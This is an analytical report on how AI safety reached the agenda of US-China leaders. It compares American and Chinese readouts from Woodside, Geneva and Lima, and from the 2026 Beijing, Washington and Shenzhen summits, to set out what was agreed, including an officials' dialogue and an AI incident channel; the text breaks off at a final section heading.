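# AI safety on the agenda of Donald Trump and Xi Jinping: what was discussed, what prompted it and what it is worth

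## How the two governments discussed AI before 2026

The safety of artificial intelligence (AI) came onto the agenda between US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping in 2026. So far the two governments have agreed on talks between officials about AI's risks and benefits, and on a channel for alerting each other to a serious AI incident. Observers disagree about why the subject reached the two leaders. Some point to Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that is alarmingly good at finding software flaws. Others point to later accidents and company warnings, and others to Beijing's own aims and the bargaining over trade.

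AI safety here means preventing serious harm from AI systems, whether through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Trump's predecessor, Joe Biden, raised it with Xi in 2023 and 2024, which led to one day of talks and one sentence about nuclear weapons. The Trump administration then did not resume the talks for more than a year.

### How a subject reaches two leaders

A meeting between the American and Chinese presidents lasts a few hours and has to cover Taiwan, trade, drugs and current wars, so officials settle most of it beforehand. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under Biden, recalled in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that a single sentence on nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate. The leaders approve what their officials have prepared and sometimes add to it, but they rarely go into detail. In *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a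 ChinaTalk podcast previewing the May 2026 summit, Julian Gewirtz, who handled China on Biden's National Security Council, expected the leaders only to agree that AI matters and leave other people to work out what to do.

Afterwards each government publishes its own summary, called a readout. Neither needs the other's consent for the wording, so the two texts can differ, and the differences are often the most useful part. "AI was on the agenda" can accordingly mean any of four things:

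- Listed: officials or leaders announce before a meeting that the subject will come up.
- Raised: at least one leader speaks about it in the room. The evidence is usually a readout or a remark to reporters, and a mention by one side alone shows mainly what that side wants known.
- Agreed: both governments publish the same commitment, in words close enough to compare.
- Carried out: officials afterwards do what the leaders promised, for example by holding the talks or opening the line.

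A subject's place on a summit agenda is a poor guide to how far talks on it will get. On the morning of his September 2026 summit with Xi, Trump posted that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is" (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Within days the two governments had announced the dialogue and the alert channel, according to a Reuters report summarised in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026).

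### Woodside and Geneva

Biden's officials wanted AI on the leaders' agenda, but Beijing at first gave the idea a "cold shoulder", Gewirtz told ChinaTalk. The Chinese were unhappy about US export controls on advanced chips and related technology, and saw little reason to discuss the dangers of AI while Washington was trying to keep the best American hardware from them. In Gewirtz's account, they agreed once they saw that other countries expected the two strongest AI powers to show some leadership and that China had little to lose by talking. Gewirtz did not claim to know whether the Americans had persuaded them or worn them down.

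Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 in Woodside, California. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), they "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" and to improve AI safety through talks between the two governments. China's state news agency, Xinhua, also reported the agreement to hold government talks on AI in *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), but did not use the words "risk" or "safety". Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, called the result modest and noted that nobody had made clear what form the talks would take or what they would cover.

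At Woodside, therefore, the two governments agreed only to talk. In private the Chinese side may have gone further. A *Los Angeles Times* article, *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), described Xi and Foreign Minister Wang Yi as apparently serious about a "red phone for AI in case of emergencies". Sullivan told the newspaper that he believed in their conviction but thought their sense of urgency was "considerably lower than ours". This is an American recollection, published two and a half years later, when an emergency line was again under discussion. There is nothing about such a line in either readout from 2023.

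The talks took six months to arrange. They took place on 14 May 2024 in a Geneva hotel and lasted seven hours, with roughly nine officials on each side, according to The Japan Times (2024). The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) names the heads of the American delegation as Tarun Chhabra, the senior director for technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, chaired for China, according to the ministry's readout, which the newsletter Geopolitechs published in translation.

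Before the Geneva talks, American officials told reporters that they wanted to exchange views on the technical risks of advanced systems and were not seeking any particular result, according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). They ruled out joint research and said that American technology protection policies, the subject the Chinese most wanted to discuss, were "not up for negotiation". The Chinese representatives still tried to reverse the tightening of limits on technology transfer, according to China-US Focus. A Carnegie fellow quoted in Semafor's *China and US hold AI talks in Geneva this week* thought that Beijing also wanted to strengthen its reputation as a responsible power with a leading role in international governance.

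The two readouts have little in common beyond courtesies. The White House reported a "candid and constructive" discussion in which the Americans raised the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". According to Geopolitechs' translation, the Chinese foreign ministry called for the United Nations to lead on AI governance and took "a stern stance" on American restrictions. Both governments acknowledged that AI carries risks and said they wished to keep communicating, but they issued no joint statement and set no date for a second round.

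Several of the Americans came home disappointed. Four people who attended told the *Los Angeles Times* that the Chinese delegation treated the danger of runaway AI as academic and soon moved the conversation to export controls. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment argues in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that the talks failed because the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted relief from export controls. Rush Doshi, a former Biden official, made a similar complaint, reported in The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*, that Beijing had sent its foreign ministry instead of a technical agency.

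That complaint is overstated, because Chinese technical agencies did attend. Both governments' accounts list the Ministry of Science and Technology, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, China's main planning commission and the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates Chinese chatbots. But the foreign ministry chaired, and presumably set limits on what the others could do. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* offers an explanation for this arrangement other than evasion: Beijing saw the dialogue mainly as a way to support the wider relationship, much as it had treated climate talks, whereas Washington saw it as a specialised channel for managing risk. Almost every account of what went wrong at Geneva also comes from the American side, and the Americans had said beforehand not to expect results. RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US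 AI Talks* (2024), written a week afterwards at a Singapore institute for international studies, described a meeting of mid-level officials for which both countries had set low expectations.

The two governments also differed over which dangers of AI to worry about. The leading American companies were trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean a system that can do any intellectual task a person can, and American officials worried about what such a system might do. China's government was pushing its companies to put AI to work in factories and services. Sullivan told the *Los Angeles Times* that the Chinese were less preoccupied with AGI and so found talk of losing control of AI rather abstract. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubted that China was as uninterested in AGI as it professed to be, and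 thought it trailed in the race because it lacked computing power. The Geneva talks do not show which explanation is right, because a government that thought the danger remote and a government that badly wanted chips would both have steered the conversation towards export controls. Sullivan also suggested a third motive, which was that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

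Even so, the two governments kept the promise made at Woodside once, by meeting in Geneva. Sullivan conceded that the meeting had no significant results but wrote that the two sides identified areas of risk that needed more work. Later that year the United States convened a network of national AI safety institutes in San Francisco and did not invite China, as Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* noted.

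### The Lima sentence

Biden and Xi last met as presidents on 16 November 2024 in Lima, Peru, eleven days after Trump won the American election. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as reported in the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). According to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), Sullivan told reporters that day that the two countries had never said this together before.

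The Chinese text matches on this point almost word for word, which makes the Lima sentence the clearest agreement on AI of the Biden years. The sentences around it match less well. Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* prints the two documents one after the other. Both mention a constructive dialogue on AI and each country's co-sponsorship of the other's AI resolution at the United Nations. Only the American version has the leaders affirming the need to address the risks of AI systems and improve AI safety, and stressing that armed forces should develop AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese version goes from international cooperation and "AI for good" straight to nuclear weapons, without mentioning military AI in general.

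Sullivan gave two reasons why it took more than a year to agree on something so obvious. Chinese officials distrust American proposals for reducing risk on principle, and Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so China would visibly break with Moscow on the issue by agreeing to it. If both reasons are right, Beijing made a concession by accepting the sentence, which is the best argument for treating it as more than a platitude.

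The sentence is still narrow. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not what leads up to it, such as the early-warning systems that detect an attack, the software that ranks possible targets or the analysis that reaches a president with minutes to choose. An AI system could shape all of these while a human still gave the order. The leaders did not define "human control" or set up a way for either side to check the other. The sentence does not contain the word AI, and only the surrounding paragraph connects it to the subject. Later descriptions have overstated the commitment. The *Los Angeles Times* wrote that the two sides had agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which is a much wider field than the decision to fire. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) called it a signed agreement, but it was a political commitment repeated in two readouts,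 with no signed document.

Some Chinese specialists see the same gap. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University has proposed expanding the sentence into detailed procedures for assessing and controlling risk, and extending it to Britain, France and Russia, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

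Biden left office two months later. AI Safety in China says the two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again before May 2026. It also credits the Geneva talks with producing the Lima sentence, which is probably too generous. If negotiating that sentence took more than a year, as Sullivan wrote, it began before the Geneva delegations were chosen, and perhaps before Woodside.

### The break of 2025

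Sullivan advised the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue. They "didn't seem particularly interested in it", Sullivan told the *Los Angeles Times*, and took a far more hands-off view of AI in general. On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, Trump repealed Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had required, among other things, that developers of the most powerful models share their safety test results with the government. On 11 February Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". China signed the summit's closing declaration, but the United States declined to.

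Gewirtz told ChinaTalk that senior officials in the Trump administration "openly mocked AI safety as a construct", and that this ruled out a dialogue with China because the United States no longer wanted one. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was subtitled "Winning the Race". Werbach said Biden's officials saw AI as a race that a country could lead without ever finishing, which left time to deal with shared dangers, while Trump's saw it as a race with a winner. On the second view, working with China on precautions takes time away from winning.

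Werbach also found more continuity than the rhetoric suggested. The administration narrowed the government's work on AI safety but kept the parts concerned with cybersecurity and with whether AI systems pursue the aims their makers intended, since failures there could damage national security. Its discussions of AI with China were about chips. Geopolitechs described export controls and access to computing power as the real focus of negotiations between the two countries for most of that year.

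The change of administration in January 2025 only partly explains the silence. The Biden administration did not hold a second round of talks in its remaining eight months after the Geneva meeting, and Trump's officials then made it policy not to hold them.

Chinese interest in AI safety rose as American interest fell. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, compared two editions of a government-backed framework on AI risk for ChinaTalk. The 2024 edition was very general and contained little on what Americans would call AI safety, while the 2025 edition gave much more space to misuse and loss of control. In September 2025, Sheehan asked people involved what this meant, and they answered, in effect, that safety was now on their agenda but they had not made up their minds about it. China also set up a counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes that year, as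 Werbach noted. By then, the Chinese officials who had found the subject abstract in Geneva might have been readier to discuss it, but the American side had stopped asking to.

Trump and Xi met once in 2025, on 30 October at Gimhae International Airport in Busan, South Korea. According to China's readout, Xi named artificial intelligence among the fields in which the two countries had good prospects for cooperation, along with illegal immigration, telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious disease. The readout does not mention risk. Trump told reporters afterwards that he and Xi had discussed chips made by Nvidia, an American company, but not Blackwell, its most advanced line. The White House fact sheet on the meeting covered rare earths, fentanyl, soybeans and tariffs and recorded no understanding on AI. This evidence suggests that Xi mentioned AI only briefly, as an opportunity, and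 that the two men agreed on nothing about its safety. Officials did not take up AI safety in the months that followed either. In May 2026, shortly after the administration had begun to change its mind, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) were still urging the two governments to start a dialogue on reducing the risks of AI, in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*.

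## What was said about AI when Trump and Xi met in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. AI came up at all three meetings. After Beijing, only the Chinese government announced that the two governments had agreed to hold talks on AI. After Washington, both governments announced the talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents. After Shenzhen, the US Treasury secretary said that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions, but no Chinese official is known to have confirmed this.

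### Beijing, 14–15 May

On 10 May, several days before the summit, American officials told reporters that they expected Trump to discuss AI guardrails with Xi, according to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026). The Wall Street Journal also reported that the White House and the Chinese government were considering regular talks on AI, which would be the first of Trump's second term. According to The Daily Signal's summary of that report, the talks would cover AI models that behave unexpectedly, autonomous military systems, and attacks by non-state actors, such as criminals or terrorists, using open-source tools.

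On 4 May, before the meeting, Trump said he would remind Xi that the United States was leading in AI, according to Renshaw's *Trump calls Xi meeting important trip, says US leads in AI* (2026).

A report that Trump and Xi talked about "AI" does not show that they talked about its dangers, because the two countries also had disputes over AI that had little to do with safety. *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by The Star, described complaints that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek were wrongfully using American models to develop cheaper products, and Beijing's order that the American company Meta undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up.

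The best evidence that Trump and Xi discussed AI comes from Trump, who spoke to reporters on Air Force One on the way home on 15 May. He said that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together" on guardrails, according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*. Asked which guardrails, he replied "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time". He also acknowledged that AI could add to biological, nuclear or cyber threats, according to The AI Track's *Trump and Xi Discuss AI Guardrails as Nvidia Chip Exports Remain Unclear*.

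Trump did not name any guardrails or recount what Xi had said about them. He said more about cyberattacks. He had raised the subject, he said, and Xi had answered by bringing up American attacks on China. Trump added that "what they do, we do too". *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, called this a surprising concession. Unlike his remark about guardrails, Trump's account of the cyberattack discussion at least sounds like a memory of an actual exchange.

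Other members of the delegation added little. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that he expected a "step-function jump" in the next models from Google and OpenAI. That may help explain the administration's new interest in the subject, but it does not describe what the leaders discussed. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the talks had not covered controls on chip exports, although Trump said that he and Xi had discussed Nvidia's H200 chip. Greer and Trump could both be right if the leaders discussed whether China wanted to buy the chip but not American export rules.

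The official texts contain less about AI than Trump's remarks. Neither government's readout explicitly mentioned AI, according to CSIS. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May announced a visit by Xi to Washington in the autumn and a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase that Chinese officials have repeated ever since.

China's foreign ministry went further than either readout. On 19 May, four days after the summit, its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that the two leaders had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and had agreed to start a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo was answering a question at a daily press briefing and did not give a date or say who would take part. In Xinhua's report, Guo spoke of developing AI and improving its governance, but did not mention risk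 or safety. Neither word appeared in Xinhua's report on the Woodside agreement in 2023.

The United States had issued no similar statement when CSIS published its analysis shortly afterwards. Senior American officials had, however, told reporters anonymously that the two governments were considering regular talks on AI risk. Because only China had put the agreement on record, the talks still counted as raised rather than agreed after the Beijing meeting. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists published by Stanford University's DigiChina, referred to the "uncertain promise" of the newly announced channels.

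The Next Web reported at the time that Trump and Xi's Beijing summit ended without a signed framework on AI, a schedule for talks or a working group. Some aggregator sites have since wrongly claimed that the two leaders signed an AI safety pact there. The claim probably grew out of Trump's remark about "possibly working together".

### Washington, 24 September

Xi's state visit in September was his first trip to Washington in more than a decade. A week before the visit, PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) reported that AI governance would probably be on the agenda. American and Chinese officials met the weekend before the summit, and Bessent focused on setting up a channel for AI incidents, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

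In public, Trump argued against restrictions on AI. Earlier in September he had called fears about AI a hoax, as Stan (2026) noted in *'Always under human control'*. On 22 September he told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States would encourage the technology instead of restraining it, and would reject any global mechanism to control it. By then he was calling it "super intelligence", or SI, because he thought the word "artificial" made it sound fake.

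On the morning of the talks, Trump wrote on Truth Social that SI would be "a big topic of discussion" but he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". He added, "That is China's position also". He also wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", presumably meaning that prosecutors at the Department of Justice could deal with misuse under existing law. Bloomberg took the post to mean that he expected no moves towards guardrails at the summit, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

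Xi's remarks that day only partly fit Trump's description of China's position. Speaking beside Trump at the White House, Xi said that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to ensure that AI is "always under human control". Trump said that they would discuss security, technology and AI, and that they could achieve much by focusing on common interests. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) called this the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity. That gives Trump too much credit, since in the remarks it quoted only Xi mentioned a danger. But Xi did not propose a rule that either country would have to follow, so Trump may have been right if he meant only that China was not asking for binding limits.

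The leaders then talked for about 90 minutes in the Oval Office. That evening, Washington time, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its account, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), which gives AI its own paragraph between trade and Taiwan. In that paragraph, Xi says the two countries may compete in AI but can cooperate even more, and should not "guard against each other", presumably a complaint about export controls. He proposes that they continue their dialogue, exchange views on AI's "risks and benefits", and jointly prevent its misuse and abuse. He also repeats that AI must stay under human control.

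The Chinese readout, as quoted by Stan, also has Trump saying that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries "should maintain dialogue and strengthen cooperation on AI". This is very different from the post he had written that morning. The wording is in the style of Chinese diplomacy, and Human Events' *Xi tells Trump US, China should 'strengthen cooperation' on AI* (2026) reports that Xi used the phrase "strengthen cooperation" about AI in public that day. Chinese officials probably reworded a friendlier, looser remark. The statement is fair evidence that Trump did not object to more talks, but weak evidence of what he said about humanity's future.

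The White House published its version, a *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the state visit, more than a day later, late on Friday night, 25 September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quoted the passage on AI. According to the fact sheet, the two countries had established a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange due by November. They had also agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

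The Chinese readout and the American fact sheet both contain the phrase about exchanging views on risks and benefits. Two governments writing independently would be unlikely to choose the same words, so officials probably negotiated the phrase before the leaders met. The Chinese government also announced the incident channel and said that the next exchange would take place in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The dialogue and the channel are therefore the two items from 2026 that were clearly agreed.

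The two governments described the history of the dialogue differently. Xi spoke of continuing it, which fits China's announcement in May. The White House presented it as established at the summit, although its reference to the "next" exchange implies at least one had already taken place. Both may have been referring to Bessent's discussions with Chinese officials the weekend before. If so, the two governments had already begun to carry out the promise China announced in May when the United States first acknowledged it in writing.

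The White House's passage on AI was about a forum and a line of communication. It did not mention misuse or human control, which were Xi's main points, or address what AI should be allowed to do.

The White House also reported that the two countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Chinese officials have shown no sign of doing so, and China's English-language readout from Shenzhen two months later still called it artificial intelligence. The name matters little, but later Chinese usage does not support the White House's report of an agreement.

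Trump soon said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. He was speaking at the launch of a government website, apparently on 29 September. He could take this position without cancelling the dialogue or the channel. The dialogue commits the two governments to exchange views and the channel commits them to pass on information about incidents, but neither requires them to govern AI together.

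### Shenzhen, 19 November

The third meeting was shorter, at about an hour, and took place on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. In their opening remarks, the two leaders praised each other warmly, and Trump spoke about oil shipments, Iran, trade and American farmers, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

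The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls on the two countries to strengthen communication and coordination "to guard against safety risks" of AI and to ensure that it always remains under human control. Xinhua reported no reply from Trump on AI, though it reported him saying that the United States does not support independence for Taiwan.

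News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026) quotes Xi, from the Chinese embassy's account, as referring to "security risks" instead of "safety risks". This may only reflect translation, since the Chinese word *anquan* covers both, but the ambiguity makes it hard to tell what Xi is offering. In English, AI safety usually suggests preventing accidents and loss of control, while AI security may also mean protecting a state from hackers and hostile governments.

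Trump described the subject in several ways on the same day. Speaking to APEC leaders before he met Xi, he opposed what he called "globalist regulation" of AI but said the technology's harmful aspects needed careful management. In a Fox News interview, he said he and Xi both favoured safety regulations and would work on reasonable rules, according to a Reuters report summarised by News Made Clear. The White House's *ICYMI* (2026) promoted the interview, and its headline included super intelligence among the subjects. Trump also told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have at least minimal guardrails but had not gone into what "minimal" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

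That last headline repeats the mistake about Beijing. Trump described an opinion he said he and Xi shared, but in the same interview he said they had not defined it. No Chinese text from the meeting uses the word "guardrails".

Other headlines exaggerated the disagreement. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) contrasted Trump's speech with Xi's words in the private meeting. But Trump was objecting to global rules, while Xi was asking for coordination between the two countries. A president could consistently reject the first and accept the second, and Trump's remarks to Fox suggest that he did.

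Bessent made the most specific claim about Shenzhen the next day. In a CNBC interview, reported by Reuters in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions and called this a major achievement of the trip. If China confirmed the agreement, it would go well beyond the 2024 Lima statement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

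Bessent described the agreement in three ways during the interview, and they do not have the same scope:

- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

The first would cover a drone choosing a target, but the third would not if a person had ordered the drone's operation. "Involved" is also weaker than the "human control" of the Lima statement, because someone who approves a machine's recommendation without time to check it is still involved. Negotiators usually spend months on such differences, so either Bessent was loosely paraphrasing an agreed text, or the leaders agreed on a general idea and Bessent supplied the wording.

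The second possibility looks more likely. Xinhua did not mention military decisions in its account of the meeting. Trump had told NBC that he and Xi had not discussed what minimal guardrails would be, which would be odd if they had agreed on one. The White House had also already reported an agreement on the name "super intelligence" that Chinese officials have not visibly followed.

Some evidence supports the American account. Xi said at the same meeting that AI must always remain under human control, and armed forces are an obvious place to apply that principle. China had already accepted it for nuclear weapons. Bessent may have heard Xi say something like this and taken Trump's assent as an agreement. But Xi's general principle does not commit China's armed forces to anything. Until Beijing confirms the military statement, it is best treated as an American report of a conversation.

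### The three meetings side by side

The last column uses the labels introduced earlier.

| Meeting | Item | American account | Chinese account | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Guardrails | Trump: talked about "possibly working together" | "Constructive exchanges" on AI, with no mention of guardrails | Listed and raised |
| Beijing, May | Talks between governments | No announcement | Foreign ministry: the leaders agreed to hold them | Raised; agreed in September |
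| Washington, September | Dialogue on risks and benefits | Established; next exchange by November | To continue; next exchange in November | Agreed, and perhaps already begun |
| Washington, September | Channel for AI incidents | Agreed to establish it | Agreed to establish it | Agreed |
| Washington, September | Misuse and human control | Not in the fact sheet's passage on AI | Xi called for both | Raised by Xi |
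| Washington, September | The name "super intelligence" | Agreed to use it | Still "artificial intelligence" in November | Claimed by the US alone |
| Shenzhen, November | Safety risks | Trump: both leaders want reasonable rules | Xi called for closer coordination | Raised |
| Shenzhen, November | Humans in major military decisions | Bessent: the leaders agreed | Not in Xinhua's account | Raised at most; agreement claimed by the US alone |

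### Whether AI was only mentioned

Even if everything in the table is accurate, AI was little more than a talking point at the Beijing meeting. CSIS concluded from Trump's remarks that the leaders had discussed very little about AI beyond working together on shared safety standards. Both governments left AI out of their readouts, so it is unlikely to have been central. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), from the conservative Heritage Foundation, found few major new deals of any kind.

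The leaders cannot have discussed AI for long in Shenzhen either. They met for one hour, presumably with interpreters, and also covered trade, drugs, illegal immigration, online fraud, Taiwan and Iran, which would have left a few minutes for AI. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that both sides might prefer to start with relatively easy subjects, such as farm trade, to show results and build trust. AI and chips were among the contentious subjects.

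The sceptical reading is less convincing for Washington. Bessent had worked on the incident channel before the leaders met, both governments announced it afterwards, and a phrase about the dialogue appears in both official texts. That takes more preparation by officials on both sides than a leader's mention of a subject does. The results were still modest. CBS News reported no major breakthroughs, and Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

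The sceptics are probably right about the conversations between Trump and Xi, since there is no evidence that the two men ever discussed the dangers of AI in detail. But they are wrong if they mean that nothing else happened, because there is good evidence that American and Chinese officials agreed on two limited arrangements and that both leaders allowed them to.

### What the record proves about Trump

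Trump's statements are hard to read as a single policy. In May he was open to working with Xi on guardrails. In September he wanted to leave AI alone, agreed to a dialogue, and then apparently said he did not want to govern AI with Xi. In November he said they both wanted safety rules.

Distinguishing talks from regulation resolves part of the contradiction. Trump consistently opposed global controls and anything he thought would slow American companies down. Neither the dialogue nor the channel imposes such controls or slows those companies, so he could reject guardrails in the morning and accept a dialogue the same day.

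Trump rejected joint governance in late September, but in November he said that he and Xi would work on reasonable rules. Domestic politics may have contributed to the change. The Republicans had lost the midterm elections in between, and when a reporter asked Trump about working with the Democrats on AI regulation, he said he would not veto reasonable safeguards, though he objected to measures that would destroy trillions of dollars in value. Alternatively, he may not have seen his two statements about joint rules as conflicting. He did not say what he would consider reasonable, either in rules agreed with Xi or in safeguards at home, so only his tone may have changed.

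The record proves only that Trump knew the two governments were discussing AI safety, spoke about it publicly around all three meetings, and let his administration announce the dialogue and the channel. It does not show that he regards loss of control over AI as a serious danger, or that he would accept any limit on American developers in return for one on Chinese developers.

### What the record proves about Xi

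Xi's statements are more consistent than Trump's, partly because almost all of them come from texts that Chinese officials prepared or edited. Trump also made unscripted remarks to reporters, but there are no comparable remarks from Xi.

The Chinese readouts show a change in what the government was willing to attribute to Xi on AI. At Busan in October 2025, Xi named AI as a promising field for cooperation, and the readout did not mention risk. The May 2026 readout left AI out. The September readout attributed six sentences on AI to him, covering competition, cooperation, misuse and human control. The November readout had only one, which was entirely about safety. Chinese readouts are carefully worded and officials throughout the government take guidance from them, so by the autumn Beijing probably wanted Xi to be known as a leader who asks for human control of AI.

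These texts don't show whether Xi worries about losing that control. Almost any government could endorse "human control", and Xi did not name a system that would violate it, offer to restrict Chinese developers or armed forces, or suggest how the United States could tell whether China was complying. The Chinese readouts do show that he asked for talks and coordination three times, counting Guo's statement in May, and that none of these requests visibly required China to give anything up.

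### Plans for Miami

The leaders expect to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the summit of the Group of 20 (G20) large economies in Miami. In July, Patrick (2026) reported in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* that Washington had stripped down the G20's agenda and was treating the summit as a setting for the two presidents to meet.

Reuters reported after Shenzhen that the business left for Miami was tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and the future of a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027. It did not list AI. The two governments could still use the Miami meeting to put Bessent's statement about military decisions in writing, if the Chinese agree that Xi made such a commitment. Bessent told CNBC that he was approaching the meeting with "a very realistic point of view".

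## The talks between officials and the channel for reporting AI incidents

American and Chinese officials have publicly acknowledged one round of talks on AI since Trump returned to office. It took place in New York in September 2026, as part of trade negotiations. The two governments promised another exchange for November, but neither appears to have reported holding one. They have agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents but have not published rules for using it.

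### From the Beijing summit to New York

Officials were discussing an emergency channel for AI before the leaders met in Beijing in May, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, summarised a Wall Street Journal report that Treasury Secretary Bessent was leading the American side and Beijing had not yet chosen a counterpart. Vice Finance Minister Liao Min, who had taken part in earlier trade talks, would have been a natural choice, but neither government is known to have confirmed that he handled AI.

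Bessent said in May that talks could begin within four to eight weeks and would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to Quartz (2026). China's foreign ministry announced the dialogue on 19 May, confirming a plan Bessent had already mentioned, as The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing* pointed out. By then, the Americans had acknowledged the plan in speech but not in writing.

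The talks should have started by about mid-July, according to Bessent's forecast. Late that month Reuters reported, citing five unnamed sources, that the two governments were now planning them for September, before Xi's visit to Washington. Quartz, summarizing the report, wrote that they had not settled the place, participants or agenda. One source said China would need another month to decide which ministries to send. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, expected officials at the first meeting to try to define only basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence).

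The delay need not mean that either government had lost interest. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the talks began, lists about nine bodies on each side with a stake in the subject, from the US National Security Agency to China's Ministry of State Security. As late as 7 September, China said only that the two sides were in contact about AI, according to China.com.cn's *Will China and the US hold an AI dialogue?* (2026).

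Quartz also reported that China wanted technical talks instead of political ones. According to most American accounts of the Geneva talks two years earlier, the Americans had wanted to discuss technical risks while the Chinese talked politics. Chinese officials may have changed their approach in response to criticism of those talks. Technical talks would also let them learn more about how the Americans test their models.

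Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, China's lead trade negotiator, finally met in New York on the weekend before the Washington summit, about four months after the Beijing summit. Bessent called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security, Roytburg reported.

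Yicai's *Ministry of Commerce: China and the US held their first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that, on 24 September, China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI during the eighth round of their trade consultations. The ministry presumably meant the first under Trump or the first within the trade talks, since the Geneva talks came earlier. The New York meeting was evidently this first dialogue, which explains why both governments promised a "next" one after the summit, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

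That meeting probably did not cover the subject in depth. People involved on the Chinese side told Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account run by Chinese state media, that time had been very short and that the two countries planned to work on specific issues in November.

### Whether the November session took place

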